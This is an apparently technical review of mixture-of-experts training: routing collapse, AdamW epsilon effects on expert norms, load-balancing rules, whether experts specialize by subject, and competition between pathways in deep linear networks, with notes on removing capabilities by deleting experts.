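Xu and colleagues tested recovery in a small language model with eight experts per layer and two active per token. They lowered one expert's average routing probability to between 0.5 and 4 percent, then resumed training without load balancing and measured how long it took to return to 5 percent. The average was 796 steps, with cases that never recovered counted as 1,024 steps, the length of the run.

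In a parallel run, they changed the gradients from one class of text so that this class could no longer favour the suppressed expert over its main rival. Recovery took 44 steps longer on average, and the share of cases that recovered fell by about nine percentage points. The signal from that class therefore helps a neglected expert recover, but the effect is small next to the 796 steps. Most of the recovery must have come from other sources, such as other classes of text or changes in the hidden states. None of these experts had lost all of its probability, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts that no token reaches.

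In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, Sha (2026) claims permanent lock-in, reporting "selective deadlock" in about a third of a video model's layers, but the evidence doesn't support this. Sha gave each layer two routed experts that were exact copies of the same network and then froze both, so neither could gain an advantage by learning. In six layers, the figures for two different router designs are also identical to the second decimal. And in most of the layers listed, the lesser-used expert's share falls between steps 2,000 and 5,000 exactly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. A share calculated from running totals would fall this way if the expert had received nothing after step 2,000, which is hard to reconcile with the gradual decline Sha describes.

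### Token counts and output weights

So far, collapse has meant that a few experts get most of the tokens, but an expert's influence also depends on its weight $p_i$ in the output. Shazeer and colleagues distinguished an expert's load, the number of examples it gets, from its "importance", the sum of its weights. They pointed out that one expert might get a few examples with large weights while another gets many with small ones.

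Suppose that a layer has four experts and activates two per token, and that each expert runs 50 times over 100 tokens. MaxVio computed from token counts is then zero. But suppose also that expert A gets 90 percent of the weight whenever it runs, and that the other three share the weight evenly when they run without it. A's weights add up to 45, against an average of 25 per expert, so MaxVio computed from weights is 0.8. A supplies almost half the output weight even though every expert processes the same number of tokens. With eight active experts per token, an expert with an average number of tokens could have up to eight times the average weight.

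Li, Jin and colleagues proposed this second version of MaxVio after studying models with about 50 billion parameters, 512 experts per layer and eight active per token. In their experiments with AdamW, later layers were prone to the familiar failure, where a minority of experts comes to dominate the output weight. In early layers, experts could receive equal numbers of tokens and still not become different from one another, much like the expert overlap that Hu and colleagues describe.

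Neither version of MaxVio detects that second failure, because interchangeable experts can have equal counts and equal weights. Li, Jin and colleagues measure the gap between the highest and eighth-highest router scores for each token. If the gap is tiny, the router scores the eight chosen experts almost equally, and probably scores the experts just below the cut about the same. They suggest that hidden states in early layers are not yet diverse enough for the router to separate tokens well. The carry-over arithmetic supports this, because when hidden states are similar, an update to one expert's router row has a similar effect on that expert's score for nearly every token. That could produce one dominant expert, but if a balancing rule keeps the counts even, many experts are more likely to receive similar tokens.

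A remedy for one failure can worsen the other. In the same experiments, a large z-loss somewhat improved the first layers but caused the last layer to collapse.

### Experts that shrink while the metrics look healthy

In August 2026, Jin, Li and colleagues, largely the same group, described a failure that affects all the routed experts of a layer at once. They trained a model with about 60 billion parameters and 32 layers. Every layer except the first had 768 routed experts, eight of them active per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. In the lower layers, the norms of the routed experts' weights (their overall size) grew at first, then shrank, ending at about a tenth of those in the healthy upper layers.

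Training and validation loss kept falling and the load-balance metrics showed nothing distinctive, so the usual metrics did not reveal the collapse. But when Jin and colleagues masked every routed expert in an affected layer, the model performed almost as well, because the layer was effectively using only its shared expert.

Part of the explanation lies in AdamW. For each weight $w$, the optimizer keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and then updates

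$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} + \lambda w\right).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives weights with small gradients roughly the same step size as weights with large ones. The constant $\epsilon$ (epsilon), usually $10^{-8}$, only prevents division by zero. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and the decay of 0.1 that Jin and colleagues used, decay alone would halve a weight in about 6,900 steps. Their training ran for 90,000 steps.

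Epsilon stops being negligible when gradients are very small. Each routed expert in this model sees on average one token in 96, and Jin and colleagues found that in the lower layers $\sqrt{v}$ could fall far below $10^{-8}$. The formula gives the following step sizes, as a share of what they would be without epsilon:

| Typical gradient ($\sqrt{v}$) | Step with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Step with $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ |
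|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 99% | 100% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 50% | 100% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 9% | 100% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1% | 99% |

Weight decay stays at full strength throughout, so the weights shrink. Smaller weights then reduce the gradients further because of how each expert is built. An expert multiplies its input by two weight matrices, multiplies the results together, and passes the product through a third matrix. If all three matrices shrink to a tenth, the output falls to roughly a thousandth. According to the gradient formulas of Ahrac and colleagues, the gradient on each matrix depends on the other two, so it falls to roughly a hundredth. A gradient of $10^{-8}$ becomes $10^{-10}$, and the step drops from half its proper size to 1 percent of it.

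In this rich-get-richer loop, the routed experts of a lower layer lose out together to the shared expert and the layers above, rather than to one another. Tokens can stay evenly divided among the routed experts throughout.

Under AdamW with weight decay, an expert that no longer gets tokens gradually loses what it learned, because its weights shrink toward zero. The unused experts in the 1991 vowel experiment had no weight decay, so they could keep what they had learned.

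Lowering epsilon to $10^{-12}$ kept the norms up, as did switching to Muon, an optimizer that applies its epsilon to the norm of a whole matrix instead of to each weight. But performance on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly. The experts had weights of normal size, but the rest of the model apparently still made little use of them.

Jin and colleagues therefore trace the problem to the first few thousand training steps. If the upper layers learn to work without the lower experts then, the lower experts' learning signal fades and they have difficulty recovering later. To prevent this, the researchers briefly train the first mixture-of-experts layer to predict the next token by itself, through the model's normal output head. The upper layers can't reduce this extra loss, so the lower experts have to become useful.

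When a model with 180 billion parameters was trained with the extra loss for the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps, the collapse did not occur. Validation loss and load balance improved, and scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, rose by 2.8 and 4.8 points. This lasting effect from an intervention in the first 3 percent of training is the best evidence for an early critical period. It is stronger evidence than the norms, because the epsilon fix restored the norms without the same benefit.

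### What each measurement detects

| Measurement | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MaxVio by token count | A few experts getting most of the tokens | Uneven output weight, interchangeable experts, inactive layers |
| MaxVio by output weight | A few experts dominating the output weight | Interchangeable experts, inactive layers |
| Gap between the highest and lowest chosen scores | A router with no real preference among experts | Experts whose outputs are too small to matter |
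| Weight norms, layer by layer | Experts that have shrunk | Experts of normal size that contribute little |
| Masking all routed experts in a layer | Layers whose experts are inactive | One expert doing all the work of a layer that matters |

Both versions of MaxVio miss inactive layers because they use the router's choices and the weights $p_i$, but not the size of the outputs $E_i(x)$ that those weights multiply.

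An even spread of tokens across experts may also reflect the balancing rule more than the router. In Kimi-K3, an openly released model, Jin and colleagues found that the balancing bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70 percent of tokens in some layers. The bias sometimes promoted experts that the router's scores had ranked below 400th. A developer studying which expert the router matches to a topic should therefore look at the scores before the bias is applied, as well as at where the tokens go.

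Collapse can be identified from the loss only by comparing it with that of another run. Shazeer and colleagues knew that a perplexity of 39.8 was bad because they had also trained the same model with balancing. Jin and colleagues saw a normal loss curve, and they could tell how much collapse had hurt the model from the improvement their remedy produced.

Masking is the most direct of these tests because it measures how much the model's performance drops without the masked experts. A small drop can mean either that the experts do nothing or that other layers can do the same job. Shrunken expert norms make the first explanation more likely. If the norms haven't shrunk, telling the two explanations apart requires masking several layers together.

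These checks matter for released models too, because Jin and colleagues also found collapsed layers in MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. The router in such a layer still sends each token to particular experts, so a developer could easily find that biology text goes to a few of them. Deleting those experts would remove almost none of the model's biology knowledge, because it is stored elsewhere.

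## What load balancing prevents and what the experts then learn

Developers rarely train a large mixture-of-experts model without a load-balancing rule, which pushes the experts to share the work evenly. This pressure affects what the experts learn, so it has usually shaped the experts that someone might want to inspect or delete in a released model.

### The auxiliary loss

The most common rule adds a penalty, the auxiliary loss, to the training loss. For $N$ experts it is

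$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for that expert. Training then minimizes the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. Expert 1 gets 70 percent of the tokens and the others get 10 percent each, while the average probabilities are 0.55 for expert 1 and 0.15 for each of the others. The penalty is 4 × (0.7 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.15) = 1.72. Even use would give 1, and sending every token to one expert with certainty would give 4.

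The token shares are counts and have no useful gradient, so training lowers the penalty by changing the probabilities. Leaving aside $\lambda$ and the averaging over tokens, the gradient on expert $i$'s score for a token is

$$N p_i \Big(f_i - \sum_j p_j f_j\Big).$$

For a token with the four probabilities above, this is 0.59 for expert 1 and −0.20 for each of the others, so gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the rest. The formula has the same form as the router's gradient from the prediction error, except that the load $f_i$ replaces $g_i$, which measured whether more of expert $i$ would help with this token. The penalty therefore pushes tokens away from a busy expert even if that expert is the best for them. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how a larger $\lambda$ makes routing more even but can harm the main task when the balancing gradients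 work against specialization.

### Balancing with a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried several values of $\lambda$ and found that small ones left the load uneven while large ones made predictions worse. Their alternative leaves the loss alone. The router adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score before it picks the highest ones, and after each batch the biases change by a fixed step:

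$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i).$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $\bar{c}$ is the average over experts, and $u$ is typically 0.001. The bias affects only which experts run, and the layer still weights their outputs by the original scores.

If expert A is overloaded and expert B underloaded, the difference between their biases shifts by 0.002 per batch. A token that scores 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B switches to B after about ten batches. A token that scores 0.90 for A and 0.30 for B would need about 300. Tokens with similar scores for both experts therefore switch first, and tokens with a much higher score for A have a fair chance of staying there.

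The bias rule balanced load much better than the auxiliary loss and slightly improved prediction. In a model with one billion parameters, switching to it reduced MaxVio, the excess load of the busiest expert, from 0.72 to 0.04 and perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50. With three billion parameters, MaxVio fell from 0.52 to 0.04 and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92.

### What is proved about the bias rule

Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the rule works toward the solution of an assignment problem, which is to give each of $T$ tokens $K$ experts so that the total score is as high as possible and each of the $E$ experts gets the same load, $L = KT/E$. When the rule lowers a crowded expert's bias, the tokens that gain least from that expert are routed elsewhere. Solving the problem exactly for every layer and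 batch would take too long, so the rule takes one small step per batch.

Han and Zhong's most concrete results assume that the scores never change. A token then moves only toward a less loaded expert. If $u$ is small enough, every expert's load eventually comes within $E - 1$ tokens of $L$ and stays there. In their experiments, with 64 experts, six active per token and about 262,000 tokens per batch, $L$ is about 24,600, so a deviation of $E - 1 = 63$ tokens would be about a quarter of one percent of $L$.

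However, $u$ must be very small for the guarantee to hold. For any two experts, each token has a difference between its two scores, and $u$ must be less than half the smallest gap between any two tokens' differences. These differences lie between −1 and 1, so among 262,000 tokens, two must have differences within 0.000008 of each other, and $u$ has to be below 0.000004. The usual value of 0.001 is more than 250 times too large for the guarantee, although the rule works well with it in practice.

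Han and Zhong also analyse scores that vary randomly from batch to batch, with steps that shrink as $u/n$ at batch $n$. They prove that the expected regret in this case, meaning the total shortfall compared with the best fixed biases in hindsight, grows only logarithmically with the number of batches.

Neither analysis includes the feedback that causes collapse, because both take the scores as given. They show that the rule can even out existing preferences, but not how it behaves while use of the experts is changing those preferences.

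Han and Zhong trained 216 models with a billion parameters each on Wikipedia text to find good settings for each balancing method. At its best setting, the auxiliary loss gave a slightly more even load than the bias rule (an imbalance of 0.074 against 0.089) but a higher validation loss (3.690 against 3.654). Wang, Gao and colleagues had found the bias rule's load more even. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference, since a weight of 1 worked best in Han and Zhong's search, while Wang, Gao and colleagues used 0.001. The two teams also measured imbalance differently.

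### One sequence or a whole batch

The effect of either rule depends on which tokens it counts when measuring load. Large training runs split each batch among many processors, and most training software computed the penalty separately on each portion, which often held only a few sequences of text. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of tokens largely determines whether experts specialize by subject.

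Suppose a batch contains one sequence of code and one equally long sequence of prose, and the router sends all the code to expert A and all the prose to expert B.

| Tokens counted | Share of A | Share of B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code sequence alone | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| The prose sequence alone | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Both sequences together | 50% | 50% | 1 |

With two experts, the penalty is 2 for complete collapse and 1 for perfect balance. The same division of labour therefore counts as a collapse when the penalty is computed on each sequence separately, and as ideal when it is computed over the whole batch.

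Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4 billion parameters, computing the load-balancing penalty over either 4 or 512 sequences at a time. With 4 sequences, the router chose most experts about equally often for code, mathematics and literature, and it chose none more than 15 percent of the time. With 512, it chose many experts more than 20 percent of the time on mathematics, and perplexity fell from 8.17 to 8.04.

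Counting more tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which might have explained the improvement. To check, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than one of the small portions. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Making the narrow penalty eight times weaker barely helped (8.16). The bias rule has the same problem, with a perplexity of 8.52 when the load was counted over four sequences and 8.08 over 512.

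The choice between narrow and wide balancing matters most early in training. In a longer run, narrow balancing ended at a perplexity of 7.38 and wide at 7.20. Switching from narrow to wide after the first tenth of training recovered slightly more than half of the difference, and switching halfway through recovered a third. This fits the earlier finding that routers in OLMoE and FLAME-MoE settle early.

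Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer an explanation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They write each token's hidden state as $h = \mu + \xi$, where $\mu$ is the part shared by all tokens in the batch and $\xi$ is the part specific to that token. The router computes expert $i$'s score as $r_i \cdot h$, so the shared part adds $r_i \cdot \mu$ to that score for every token. Experts for which this amount is larger have an advantage across the entire batch. For a simplified load-balancing penalty and small scores, they prove that a router close to the penalty's minimum must make these amounts nearly equal across experts, so $\mu$ has almost no effect on routing.

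The features that tokens share depend on the batch. In a batch of pure code, $\mu$ includes the features that mark the text as code, so the penalty trains the router to ignore the information it would need to send code to its own experts. In a mixed batch, $\mu$ contains only the features that code shares with the other text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this may explain the result of Qiu and colleagues, but they did not train models to test it.

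They looked for the effect in released models. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an auxiliary loss, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores do not become alike to the same degree because the router responds only weakly to the direction those states share. They found no sign of this suppression in Trinity-Mini, which was trained with a bias rule. But Trinity-Mini also used a different optimizer, and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss.

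### A congestion model of expert load

Balancing pressure might also change over the course of training. One way to study this is to treat routing as a congestion game, the standard model of drivers choosing among roads that slow down as they fill up. *Congestion or Temperature?* (Mouzouni, 2026) does this with tokens as the drivers and experts as the roads. An expert with quality $q_i$ and load share $\mu_i$ is worth $q_i - \gamma \mu_i$ to a token, so $\gamma$ measures how much crowding lowers an expert's value.

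The first version of this work, from April 2026, reported that $\gamma$ went through three phases while OLMoE trained, rising from 14 to almost 40 and later falling from 27 to 9. Mouzouni withdrew that result in November because the three phases mostly reflected changes in a constant shared by all of a token's scores. Adding such a constant doesn't change the token's routing, but it changed the estimate of $\gamma$. At one checkpoint, adding 0.5 raised the estimate from 31.5 to 76.

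Mouzouni then refitted the model to 14 OLMoE checkpoints, from training step 5,000 to the finished model, using 673 tokens of text. When the softmax temperature could also vary, the best-fitting $\gamma$ was zero in 223 of the 224 combinations of layer and checkpoint.

A $\gamma$ of zero doesn't rule out balancing pressure. Near an even load, crowding has almost the same effect as raising the temperature by $\gamma$ divided by the number of experts. With 64 experts, a $\gamma$ of 6.4 is nearly equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1, and the two can't be distinguished from average loads. Also, if a router has learned to avoid crowded experts, its scores would already reflect this, and the model uses those scores as its measure of quality.

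The temperature that best converts average scores into loads fell from 0.95 to 0.90 by step 25,000 and then rose to 1.08. The load balance hardly changed after the first few checkpoints. On this small sample, the busiest expert received between 4.0 and 4.4 times the average load throughout, so a model trained with a balancing penalty can still be quite unbalanced on a particular set of texts.

Even the best-fitting version predicted loads on new text with an error of 0.205, about twice the 0.096 expected from sampling noise. Mouzouni attributes the gap to different kinds of tokens being routed to different experts. The model cannot represent this specialization because it assigns each expert a single quality.

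### The "Standing Committee"

If balanced experts divided the work by subject, questions about law and chemistry would go to different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested this on three models, using MMLU questions grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities and law. For each domain, they averaged the router's weights at the last token of each question. They then selected experts that ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of domains, where $k$ is the number of active experts. From these, they kept the experts with the best combinations of high and stable rank, a group they call a Standing Committee.

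Any two domains shared most of their top experts. The average Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both groups divided by the number in either, was about 0.87 in all three models. For groups of eight, this means seven or eight experts were the same.

| Model | Experts per layer (active) | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where this exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
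| OLMoE | 64 (8) | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

In Wang, Xu and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures, the committee receives the majority of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, though the researchers conclude that it does so consistently. Even the weakest committees get many times an even share. The strongest committees of the three models are in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has two shared experts that process every token. Its designers intended these shared experts to free the others to specialize.

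Measuring routing at the last token is a more serious limitation. Multiple-choice prompts often end with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:". If the study's prompts did, it compared routing for nearly the same token across nine domains. A router could send tokens at that position mostly to a few experts and still spread all the other tokens evenly, which would explain how a committee can exist in a balanced model.

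Another test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite used web text in ten languages, where the last tokens vary more. Committees appeared there too, with 12 to 66 percent of the routing weight, but they consisted mostly of different experts. Of the 28 committee members in the 14 layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues list, only eight are also in the same layer's committee for MMLU. Committee membership therefore seems stable across subjects within one format, but much less stable across kinds of text.

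In several domains, words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to the same committee members, while technical terms were scattered over many experts. This finding comes from a case study of selected words, but it agrees with *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), which classifies 44 to 54 percent of expert specialization as syntactic rather than semantic under two types of router.

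Wang, Xu and colleagues also disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, which have committees of one to three experts, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39 percent to 12, 9 and 3 percent. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, and more than a third of the responses contained no answer, so the model had apparently lost the ability to answer in the expected form. One would expect this if these experts handle the structure of the prompt. But the researchers did not disable other experts that are used equally often for comparison, so the damage may not be specific to committees.

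### Routing by the geometry of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that committees reflect information that all texts share, such as syntax. Expert $i$'s scores for two tokens with hidden states $h$ and $h'$ differ by $r_i \cdot (h - h')$. If the hidden states are close in the directions the router responds to, each expert's scores for the two tokens are close, and the tokens go to mostly the same experts. On this account, the experts divide text by differences that the rest of the network has already put into the hidden states.

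They compared pairs of tokens from web text in five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, as the argument requires, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. Similar hidden states are therefore sufficient for similar routing but not necessary, although the paper's abstract claims both.

The account allows for some specialization by subject. Hidden states from a mathematics corpus differ from those from general web text, and the router sends the two kinds of text to somewhat different experts. But the geometry gives no reason to expect the experts' divisions to match human categories, and at a finer scale they often don't.

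Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave three mixture-of-experts models solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems, and recorded which experts each solution activated. Two solutions shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, on average, whether they came from different models solving the same problem or from the same model solving different problems. The writing model's style thus influenced routing about as much as the problem did. Since all the texts were mathematical, the test provides little evidence about broader divisions such as mathematics versus law.

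An ablation test that uses only prompts can miss what an expert contributes when the model writes. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. On prompts alone, the prediction loss rose by less than 10 percent, so the other 20 experts looked dispensable. When the text also included the model's responses, the loss rose substantially.

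### Experts whose outputs can be read directly

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) presents evidence that individual experts can have clear meanings if they are narrow enough. Each expert in the paper has rank 1, meaning it measures the hidden state along one direction, applies a nonlinear function, and adds some amount of one output vector. Multiplying this vector by the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into word scores shows which words the expert makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome.

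The models have eight layers with 1,024 experts each. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words of all 8,192 experts and classified 15 percent as clear specialists. Another 8 percent turn one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12 percent absorb very common tokens and fragments. The remaining 65 percent mix several meanings to a moderate degree, although the paper describes rank-1 experts as having a single meaning "by construction".

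They also changed the experts to see whether the labels predict behaviour:

| Intervention | Effect on the probability of words in the category |
|---|---|
| Blocking one expert for time words | −34% |
| Blocking one expert for place names | −23% |
| Blocking one expert for numbers | about 0 |
| Blocking one expert for discourse words ("moreover") | −0.4% |
| Rewriting the output vector of an expert for place names | −46% |
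| Steering the router toward an expert for time words | +321% (median of 44 prompts) |

The rewriting test is the most convincing, since it left unrelated prompts unchanged. The router rarely chose the two experts whose blocking had almost no effect for the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this is a weak control. Only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts run for each token, so a random one was probably idle. Blocking another expert that was active on the same prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

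The results for removal are less encouraging than those for steering. Removing the expert for time words left about two thirds of the probability of such words, and blocking up to 99 of its neighbours as well made no further difference, so the rest of the ability must have been elsewhere in the model. Steering toward military and legal words also worked much less well, with increases of about 20 percent. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that content relevant to safety may be more spread out.

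These findings don't contradict the geometric account, which is about how tokens reach experts, not what the experts add to the hidden state. Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, so the narrowness of the experts probably matters more than the type of router. But the models have only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia text. An expert in a large language model has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and no single list of words describes its output.

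### Specialization after fine-tuning

A developer could also force experts to specialize by controlling the data each one is trained on. Ticinovic and Han (2026), in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, gave a small model one expert for images and one for text, and trained them on separate data. The experts specialized, but only at the level of whole objects. They captured "car", for instance, but did not link a colour to it.

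When Ticinovic and Han then fine-tuned the model on images and text together, the standard training loss overwrote this structure. The internal representations now grouped inputs only by whether they were images or text, no longer by what they depicted. Ticinovic and Han attribute this change to expert collapse within layers. The setup is much simpler than a large language model, but it illustrates the general risk that gradient descent can undo a division between experts if nothing in a later training stage favors keeping it. A developer would therefore have to check after every stage which expert does what.

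### Equal load and removable capabilities

Equal load rules out collapse but not a random division of the tokens, as the coin-toss example showed. Deleting one of two equally loaded experts would remove a subject if they have divided the tokens by subject, but would damage every subject if they have divided the tokens by syntax. If the division is random, the deletion might change very little, because the other expert could have learned the same things.

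Equal load can even make rare subjects harder to separate. Suppose that hazardous biology makes up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, and that a layer has 64 experts, of which one runs per token. Under perfect balance, each expert processes about 1.6 percent of all tokens. Even if one expert received all the hazardous biology, it would make up only about 6 percent of that expert's tokens. If eight experts ran per token, each would process 12.5 percent of all tokens, and the hazardous biology would be less than 1 percent of that expert's share. Deleting the expert would therefore remove a great deal besides hazardous biology.

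Common subjects have the opposite problem. If code makes up 30 percent of the tokens in the layer with one active expert per token, perfect balance spreads it over at least 20 experts. Balancing divides the work by number of tokens, whereas a developer would want to divide it by capability. Wide batches allow individual texts to use the experts unevenly, but the training data as a whole must still be spread evenly. To get an expert that contains one rare capability and little else, a developer would have to exempt that expert from the balancing rule.

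## Competition between neurons

In a mixture of experts, the router decides which experts process a token. The neurons of an ordinary layer have no router and all receive the same input, but a few can take over a job from the rest. Some learning rules are designed to do this by picking a winner for each input. Gradient descent can do it without such a rule, because all the neurons learn from the same error, and a neuron that reduces the error leaves less error for the others to learn from.

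### Competitive learning and dead units

In 1985 David Rumelhart and David Zipser described competitive learning, a way for a network to sort inputs into groups without labels. Each unit has one weight per input value, so units and inputs can be pictured as points in the same space. For each input $x$, the closest unit wins, and only the winner's weights $w$ change:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(x - w).$$

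With $\alpha = 0.1$, the winner moves a tenth of the way toward the input. That makes it more likely to win similar inputs later, and ideally each unit ends up in the middle of its own cluster.

Whether a unit ever wins depends on where the units start. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 and 2, equally common, and that unit A starts at 2.5 and unit B at 4. A is closer to both inputs, so it wins every time and ends up hovering around 1.5. B never wins, so it stays at 4 as a dead unit, even though the network would match the inputs more closely with A at 1 and B at 2.

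*Is Competitive Learning an Adequate Account of Free Classification?* (Zwickel and Wills, 2002) describes one remedy, which is to let the losing units learn too, but much more slowly. If unit B moves a thousandth of the way toward each input it loses, it drifts toward 1.5 and gets close enough to win an input at 2 within about 900 inputs.

Duane DeSieno proposed another remedy in 1988 and called it a "conscience". Each of the $N$ units keeps a running average $p_i$ of how often it wins. The winner is the unit with the smallest value of

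$$|x - w_i|^2 - b_i, \qquad b_i = C\Big(\frac{1}{N} - p_i\Big),$$

so a unit that wins more than its fair share has to be closer than its rivals to win again. In the example, the squared distance from an input at 2 is about 0.25 for A and 4 for B. With $C = 10$ and both averages starting at 50 percent, A's handicap outweighs this difference once A's average passes 69 percent. B then wins an input at 2 and moves toward it. Eventually B sits at 2 and A at 1, each wins half the time, and both biases are zero.

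The conscience is nearly the same as the load-balancing bias rule of Wang, Gao and colleagues. Both can split a common kind of input among several units, whether or not this produces better groups.

Dead units are still a practical problem in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to inspect language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or more. A feature that is inactive on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead for much the same reason as unit B. The dictionary then has fewer usable features than its size suggests.

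### Pathways that share one error

Competition without an explicit rule for picking a winner is easiest to analyse in a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. The network can compute only linear functions, but its learning is nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the weights in the other layers. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derive general equations for networks made of many deep linear pathways, with gates that switch pathways on or off for each input. A simple case of these equations can be worked out by hand.

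Take several pathways side by side, each with $L$ layers, whose outputs add up. Together they have to reproduce one pattern in the data, which has strength $s$. If every layer of a pathway has the same weight $a$ (a balanced pathway), the pathway's strength is $c = a^L$. The gradient on one layer is the product of the other layers' weights times the remaining error, so each weight grows at the rate $a^{L-1}(s - \text{total strength})$. For the pathway as a whole this gives

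$$\frac{dc}{dt} = L\, c^{\,2 - 2/L}\,(s - \text{total strength}).$$

The remaining error is the same for all pathways, so their growth rates differ only through $c^{2-2/L}$. With two layers the exponent is 1, which is proportional reinforcement, so the ratio between two pathways stays constant. With more layers the exponent is above 1, and the strongest pathway's share grows.

The table shows the outcome for two pathways with starting strengths of 0.02 and 0.01 and $s = 1$. The last column repeats the calculation with both starting strengths a hundred times smaller.

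| Layers | Leader's initial growth relative to the other pathway | Final shares | Final shares from 0.0002 and 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 88% and 12% | 99.4% and 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.8 times | 94% and 6% | 99.9% and 0.1% |

The difference between the two pathways' values of $c^{2/L-1}$ stays constant during training, and this determines their final shares. With three layers, the difference starts at 4.64 − 3.68 = 0.96. The only two strengths that add up to 1 and give this difference are about 0.88 and 0.12.

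This competition ends when the error reaches zero, whereas draws from an urn can continue indefinitely. The weaker pathway keeps whatever it has learned by then. Smaller starting weights make the competition longer and the result more lopsided. If a developer deleted the leading pathway of the three-layer network, 12 percent of the pattern would remain. With further training, the other pathway would learn the rest, starting from a strength of 0.12, twelve times its initial strength.

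In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) worked out the effect of depth. They trained networks with two pathways, each 1,000 units wide, to associate eight objects with their properties. With two layers, the pathways shared each pattern roughly evenly. With three or four layers, the sharing became uneven, and with seven, each of the strongest patterns was concentrated in one pathway. Networks with ReLU or tanh, two common nonlinear activation functions, showed the same trend.

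Pathways compete separately for each pattern, so different patterns can end up in different pathways, but nothing in the equations forces them to. Shi and colleagues found that the assignment changed with the random starting weights, and they note that separate patterns do not in general tend to end up in separate pathways. The division of labour is accidental, as in the earlier example of a router with separate scores for code and prose.

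A lead can come from an early handicap to a competing pathway, as well as from chance differences. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) temporarily handicapped one of two pathways early in training. The other pathway learned more of the pattern as a result, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks, up to the 13 layers tested.

### Why shared pathways tend to win

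The pathways discussed so far differ only in their starting strength. Saxe and colleagues also compare pathways that serve different numbers of tasks, and find that the pathway serving the most tasks has the advantage.

In Saxe and colleagues' main example, a network has ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, and each of the 100 combinations is a task. The network could solve each task through a dedicated pathway or send all of them through one shared hidden layer. A dedicated pathway learns only from its own task, which is a hundredth of the data, while the shared layer learns from all of it. At equal weights, the shared hidden layer learns 100 times as fast as its counterpart in a dedicated pathway, and the layers before and after it learn ten times as fast. Saxe and colleagues conclude that when both kinds of pathway exist in one network, the shared one comes to dominate.

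The shared solution helps the network generalize. When the network had trained on about 40 percent of the combinations, the shared solution dominated reliably and the network could perform combinations it had never seen. The result held on altered versions of two image datasets, though only with small starting weights and hand-set gates.

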